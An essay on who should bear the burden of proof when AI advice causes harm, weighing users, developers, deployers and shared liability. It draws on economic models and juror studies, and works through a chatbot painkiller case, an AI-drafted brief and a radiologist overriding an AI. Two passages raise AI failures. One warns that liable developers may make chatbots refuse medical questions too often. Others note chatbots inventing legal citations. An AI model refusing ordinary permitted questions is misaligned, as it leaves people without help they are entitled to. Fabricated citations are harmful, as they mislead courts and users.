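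The presumption of capacity gives little support for requiring a person who relied on an AI recommendation to prove that she decided sensibly. Under that presumption, she does not even have to prove that she is able to decide. A defender can reply that people who are free to decide should answer for the results, but that is a separate moral claim.

The second premise is true but easy to overstate, because the woman with back pain knows she takes rivaroxaban but may not know that it matters. The third premise holds when she takes a tablet on a chatbot's advice, but not when her doctor consults the system without telling her.

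The fourth is the best practical reason for this position. People who ask a chatbot at night because they can't afford a doctor lose the most if it refuses medical questions. But a burden on users can also reduce people's access when the user is a professional. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, model a US rule that exposes health care providers to liability if their use of an algorithm disadvantages a protected group of patients. In the model, a little liability makes physicians consult the system less often for patients it serves less well, including some it would have helped. With more liability, the developer improves the system's accuracy for those patients, and physicians start using it for them again. The model shows that the effect on access may depend on the size of the liability, though it isn't evidence of what physicians do.

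Many people seem to share the intuition behind the user position. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 US adults to act as jurors in invented cases. In one, a man with kidney problems followed a weight-loss plan that a friend had got from an AI system, but ignored its advice to see a doctor. Participants divided the fault among the man, his friend and the company, giving the man 64% on average. The researchers wrote the story so that the company did nothing to cause the harm, so this result doesn't show how jurors would treat a chatbot that should have asked a question. One participant later moved 10% of the fault to the company, which could have trained the system to ask in several ways about existing conditions.

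### The developer

One argument for placing the burden on the developer is that a user sees only her own conversations, while the developer can test its system on thousands of people and count how often they go wrong. The developer also decides whether the chatbot asks about other medicines and how confident it sounds, and makes money when people use it. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) also places the burden on developers for health advice. It argues that reliability has to be built in before the public sees the answers, and recommends extending doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that offer medical guidance.

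The developer is in the best position to measure failures, because outsiders usually can't see the logs or test a version before its release, and they can't fix what they find. Outsiders can measure failures too, as Bean and colleagues did when they tested three chatbots they hadn't built.

The point about profit can mean that whoever gains from a risky activity should pay for its harms, though a critic can reply that users gain too, often without paying. It can also mean that developers are better able to bear the cost. In a 1944 California case, Justice Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. A woman with a serious bleed can't spread her costs that way. This argument applies even if the developer did nothing wrong, but it is about who should pay. If developers had to compensate everyone their products injured, courts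 would seldom need to ask what the user understood.

A more troubling objection is that developers would become too cautious. A developer that has to pay when its answer hurts someone, but not when its refusal leaves someone in pain, will refuse too often. A regulator can correct for this by requiring evidence about both kinds of mistake, as the FDA can when it counts people who wrongly turn down a medicine that suits them. A court can't easily do the same, because hardly anyone sues over advice they never received.

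### The deployer

One view is that a hospital using AI should have to show that its arrangement works, because it chose the task, the staff and the time allowed. The developer may not know, for example, that the hospital gives its radiologists thirty seconds per scan.

Green (2021) makes the most developed argument of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people behave. Most of the research suggested that people can't provide the oversight these policies prescribe. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors. Staff can override the algorithm, but this often makes decisions worse. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations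 to release defendants before trial, which led to more detentions.

Green also argues that a promise of oversight makes a poor system look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and that it must then be good enough to do so.

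Green would therefore reverse the burden. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing that it suits the decision. If staff were to work with the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Researchers would test the algorithm in a laboratory, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. But where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm decide mostly alone.

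Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains why the person at the controls so often gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. Two junior pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, had to fly by hand. They stalled the plane and all 228 people aboard died. American headlines focused on the pilots. One typical report mentioned further down the article that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on that model, though not yet on this plane.

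Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made a fatal mistake, but she argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to the control they had. She limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and gives a counterexample. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. By then, months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

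The mock jurors sometimes did something similar. In 97 of their 389 usable judgments, they assigned some fault to the AI system itself, then divided the blame again after learning that an AI system can't legally be at fault. In 71 of the 97, part of the system's share went to the victim or the person who had used the AI, though the company could have been assigned all of it. Most of those participants had roughly scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 cases the victim or the user got more than a proportional share. Botero Arcila, in *AI Liability in Europe*, cites research suggesting that courts also tend to place liability on the human who works with the system. She objects that this gives the wrong party a reason to be careful if that person could do little to prevent the harm.

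Green's proposal has its own drawbacks. A hospital must run a study before using a helpful system, but it can carry on without one and prove nothing, even if its doctors miss many brain bleeds. A small clinic can't afford such a study. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that a deployer who verifies a system pays the full cost, while everyone else shares what it learns, so each deployer verifies too little if liability is weak. Clinics could pool their tests, or rely on a developer's tests and check only that their own patients and working conditions are similar. When someone uses a general chatbot at home, there is no separate deployer.

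### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists often set fairness aside and ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. Making that party bear the loss gives it a reason to prevent the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* qualifies this argument with a point from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accidents: where several parties can each reduce the harm, any party the rule leaves out will tend to do too little to prevent it.

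If a million people asked a chatbot about painkillers and each spent ten minutes checking the answer against a leaflet or with a pharmacist, the checking would take about 167,000 hours. A study in which 1,300 people each spend an hour takes 1,300 hours of participants' time. Even if staff work and analysis brought the total to ten times that, the developer could run twelve such studies in the hours users would spend checking.

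Even if none of the study's 1,300 participants made a dangerous mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 430, or 2,300 people in a million. And no study can reveal that this woman forgot to mention her blood thinner. Only she can supply that fact, and she probably needs a prompt. A question on the screen that takes five seconds to read would take a million users about 1,400 hours in total. If 2% of them take a blood thinner, and only they spend ten minutes checking, that adds about 3,300 hours. Including the study, the total is about 6,000 hours, less than 4% of the time it would take for everyone to check.

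The least burdensome arrangement in this example needs work from both sides, since the developer finds out what to ask and the user answers. But the developer loses nothing when users spend hours checking, so it may not pay for the study without a rule or the threat of liability.

### How liability changes what people do

Economists have built models of how users and developers respond to liability. In Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, a user's reason to check a little more carefully is:

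gain from checking = her share of the loss × the error rate she expects × the chance that there is a reason to stop × the size of the loss

If a system errs 10% of the time and a user thinks it errs 5% of the time, she has half as much reason to check its recommendations as she should. If she also bears only half of the loss from an error, she has only a quarter as much reason as she should.

Obidzinski and Oytana find that full user liability works best when users judge the system's accuracy correctly. Such users check as much as they should and pay more for a more accurate system, which rewards the developer for improving it. If users overestimate the system's accuracy, making the developer bear part of the loss can help, but not always, because it also gives users less reason to check.

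De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) are much less favourable to user liability in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, mainly because they assume users can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy. In their model, a user who is liable for harm to others checks and decides efficiently, but the developer invests nothing because it can't charge more for an improvement users can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the user may become careless.

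One of their numerical examples shows the trade-off. A risky action gains the user 4, but in 30% of cases it turns out badly, doing 20 of harm to other people and 4 to the user's reputation. Checking reduces the user's payoff by 0.2 and detects 80% of the system's hallucinations. By their formulas, a liable user who gets a favourable recommendation checks it only if the chance that the system is working from sound information is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range the user doesn't take the risk at all, and above it checking isn't worthwhile. A user who can pass the 20 on to the developer never checks. But developer liability still gives the better overall result if the initial chance of sound information is above about 65%. Starting from 80%, a liable developer would raise that chance to about 89%, while a developer without liability would leave it unchanged.

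These figures are for harm to other people. De Chiara and colleagues note that a user who bears all the harm herself already behaves as if she were liable. The woman with back pain has reason to avoid a bleed regardless of who pays for it. Making her prove that she relied on the chatbot sensibly would therefore do little to make her more careful, but would weaken the developer's reason to improve its product.

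They also consider making the user liable unless she can prove that she checked, in which case the developer pays. In their model, this rule leads people to check too much, because they do it to protect themselves. The rule also requires records that a hospital or a law firm might keep but a person at home wouldn't.

The two models differ partly on whether users can tell how good a system is. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this with 330 people in a simulated market. In each of 30 decisions, participants either made a judgement themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or handed it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

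Participants who knew nothing about the systems learned very little about how many were bad, even though they saw whether each decision was right. Other participants saw an accuracy label for each system, though a third of the bad systems also had a high label because their flaws lay in their data. The labels didn't change how often people used AI, but they helped people avoid bad systems. People with labels also earned more, although the gain could have been due to chance when nine of the ten systems were bad. Another 30 people had full information about nine bad systems and one good one. They could identify the good system every time, yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions.

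This evidence suggests that De Chiara and colleagues' assumption is closer to the truth when developers disclose nothing, and that even a rough label makes it fairer to expect users to choose well. Even with full information, people did not behave like the ideal users in either model. However, the set of systems changed after every decision, so participants could not get to know one system as a regular chatbot user might. They also chose whether to hand over a decision, which is different from weighing advice.

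### A divided burden

One argument is that the burden should be divided, because no party has all the evidence and each can prevent some of the harm. Each party would therefore show what it can establish most easily. The developer would show how often people in the user's position reach the wrong decision, and what its chatbot asks them. A deployer would show that its staff had the time, training and authority to disagree with the system, and that they catch enough of its errors. The user would show what she typed, what she already knew and what she did next. Because evidence costs money, the parties would have to produce more of it as the stakes rise, and none for a film recommendation.

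The parties may all blame each other, leaving an injured person to fight several at once. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. Under this rule, an injured person can collect full compensation from any one party at fault, which must then recover the others' shares from them. They acknowledge that the rule wouldn't help when jurors move the blame from the AI system to the injured person and none to the user, as they did in 23 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system.

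A developer might also avoid running tests so that it has no bad results to disclose. Putting the burden of showing on the developer counters this if the developer loses when it has no results. But the rule has to specify beforehand which results are required, and a general chatbot answers questions on everything. Someone would have to decide which topics are dangerous enough to require a study, and they would miss some. With a simpler rule that always put the burden on one party, everyone would at least know who had it.

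### Three cases

Suppose the woman forgets to mention her rivaroxaban, takes the ibuprofen and bleeds. If the burden is on her, she probably loses, because the answer was reasonable for what she typed. That seems harsh, since she would have needed to know about the danger to mention the drug. If the burden is on the developer, it has to show that its chatbot usually asks about other medicines, and it might succeed even though the chatbot didn't ask her. The deployer position applies only if, say, a pharmacy offers the chatbot, in which case the pharmacy should show that the chatbot is safe for customers with prescriptions.

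Dividing the burden works best here, because most of the disputed facts can be checked in the log. If the chatbot asked what else she took and she answered "nothing", she has to explain why. The developer has to explain why the chatbot never asked, if the log shows that it didn't. If she mentioned rivaroxaban and the chatbot told her that ibuprofen was fine, she supplied the fact that only she had. A strict defender of the view that users should bear the burden could still ask why she didn't ring a pharmacist.

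When a tenant without a lawyer files an AI-drafted brief, her mistakes waste her landlord's and the court's time and money. It is fair to hold her responsible for citing invented cases, because she can check whether a case exists, but much less fair to make her show that a real case supports her argument.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that fabricated citations are a foreseeable result of how these systems work. It mainly concludes that lawyers can't call such errors an unimaginable surprise, but it also suggests that claims against developers may become viable. The developer isn't a party to the eviction case, however, so placing the burden there wouldn't help the judge decide what to do with the brief. If a legal aid organisation supplied the tool, it could reasonably be required to show how often the tool misdescribes real cases.

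When a brief cites invented cases, the court itself may be the cheapest cost avoider. Software can already detect such cases reliably, so a clerk could run every filing through it and give the tenant a chance to correct her brief. The positions cover only users, developers and deployers, and leaving out the court is a weakness.

In the third case, a radiologist overrules a system that is usually better than she is. Under the user position, she would have to justify each decision, which she may not be able to do in words. The developer can show which kinds of scan its system misreads, but not what she noticed in this scan. The hospital can do the most, because it can follow up her patients and count how often she was right.

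The system's better average doesn't show that the radiologist was wrong to overrule it, since she chooses when to disagree. Suppose she overrules it on 100 yes-or-no readings. If she is right in 60, patients get 20 more correct readings than if she had always deferred. If she is right in only 40, they get 20 fewer. With 60 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for her success rate runs from about 50% to 69%, so even 100 cases are barely enough to show that she helps. Green's position fits this case well, because the hospital can combine the results of all its radiologists. It could still be reasonable to require her to note her reason at the time, however roughly, so that a later reader can tell whether she had considered the decision carefully.

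### Whether accuracy makes understanding unnecessary

Having users check every answer makes less sense as systems improve. Suppose one answer in 200 is dangerously wrong, and ten minutes of checking catches 80% of such errors. Users then spend about 42 hours checking for each error they catch. If the rate falls to one in 20,000, they spend about 4,200 hours, which few people would think worthwhile for most questions. In both economic models, a well-informed user checks less, or stops checking, as the system becomes more accurate. Requiring people to understand a system before they use it could also discourage them from using good systems. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, people with full information already used good systems too little.

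But an accuracy figure may not include the mistake that matters. The chatbot correctly answered the question the forgetful woman typed, so a test that marks answers to typed questions would count no error. Greater accuracy on such a test wouldn't protect her, but a chatbot that asked about her medicines would.

Someone also has to establish that the system is as accurate as claimed, and check again after each update. Users who sensibly stop checking its recommendations also stop noticing and reporting errors, so the developer or a regulator has to look for them. Greater accuracy is therefore a reason to shift the burden from users showing that they understood to developers showing that their systems work.

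For some decisions, the main reason to want a person who understands is something other than accuracy. Green argues that sentencing involves balancing conflicting aims, and that a better prediction of who will reoffend doesn't determine how to balance them.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Better evidence could settle much of this dispute. Researchers could measure how often chatbots ask for missing facts and whether users answer truthfully. They could also compare how often chatbots refuse medical questions in places with strict and lenient liability rules for developers, and hospitals could publish what happened when their doctors overrode AI recommendations. Someone who favours user liability because they think people can recognise a good system should change their mind if the evidence shows that people can't. Evidence that developer liability mostly leads to refusals should make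 its supporters less confident.

Some people would still think that an adult who freely took a risk should bear the loss, even if a company could have prevented it cheaply, while others would think that a company that profits from advice owes something to the people it misleads, however careful it was. People would also disagree about whether to consider going without good advice as harmful as getting bad advice.

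Some disputes that sound factual also involve values. Whether the woman's reliance was "reasonable" depends on how much checking a society wants to demand of people in pain. If one answer in 20,000 is dangerously wrong, about 50 in a million users will get a dangerous answer. Two people can agree on that figure, and on the thousands of hours of checking needed to catch each error, and still disagree about whether those 50 should have checked.
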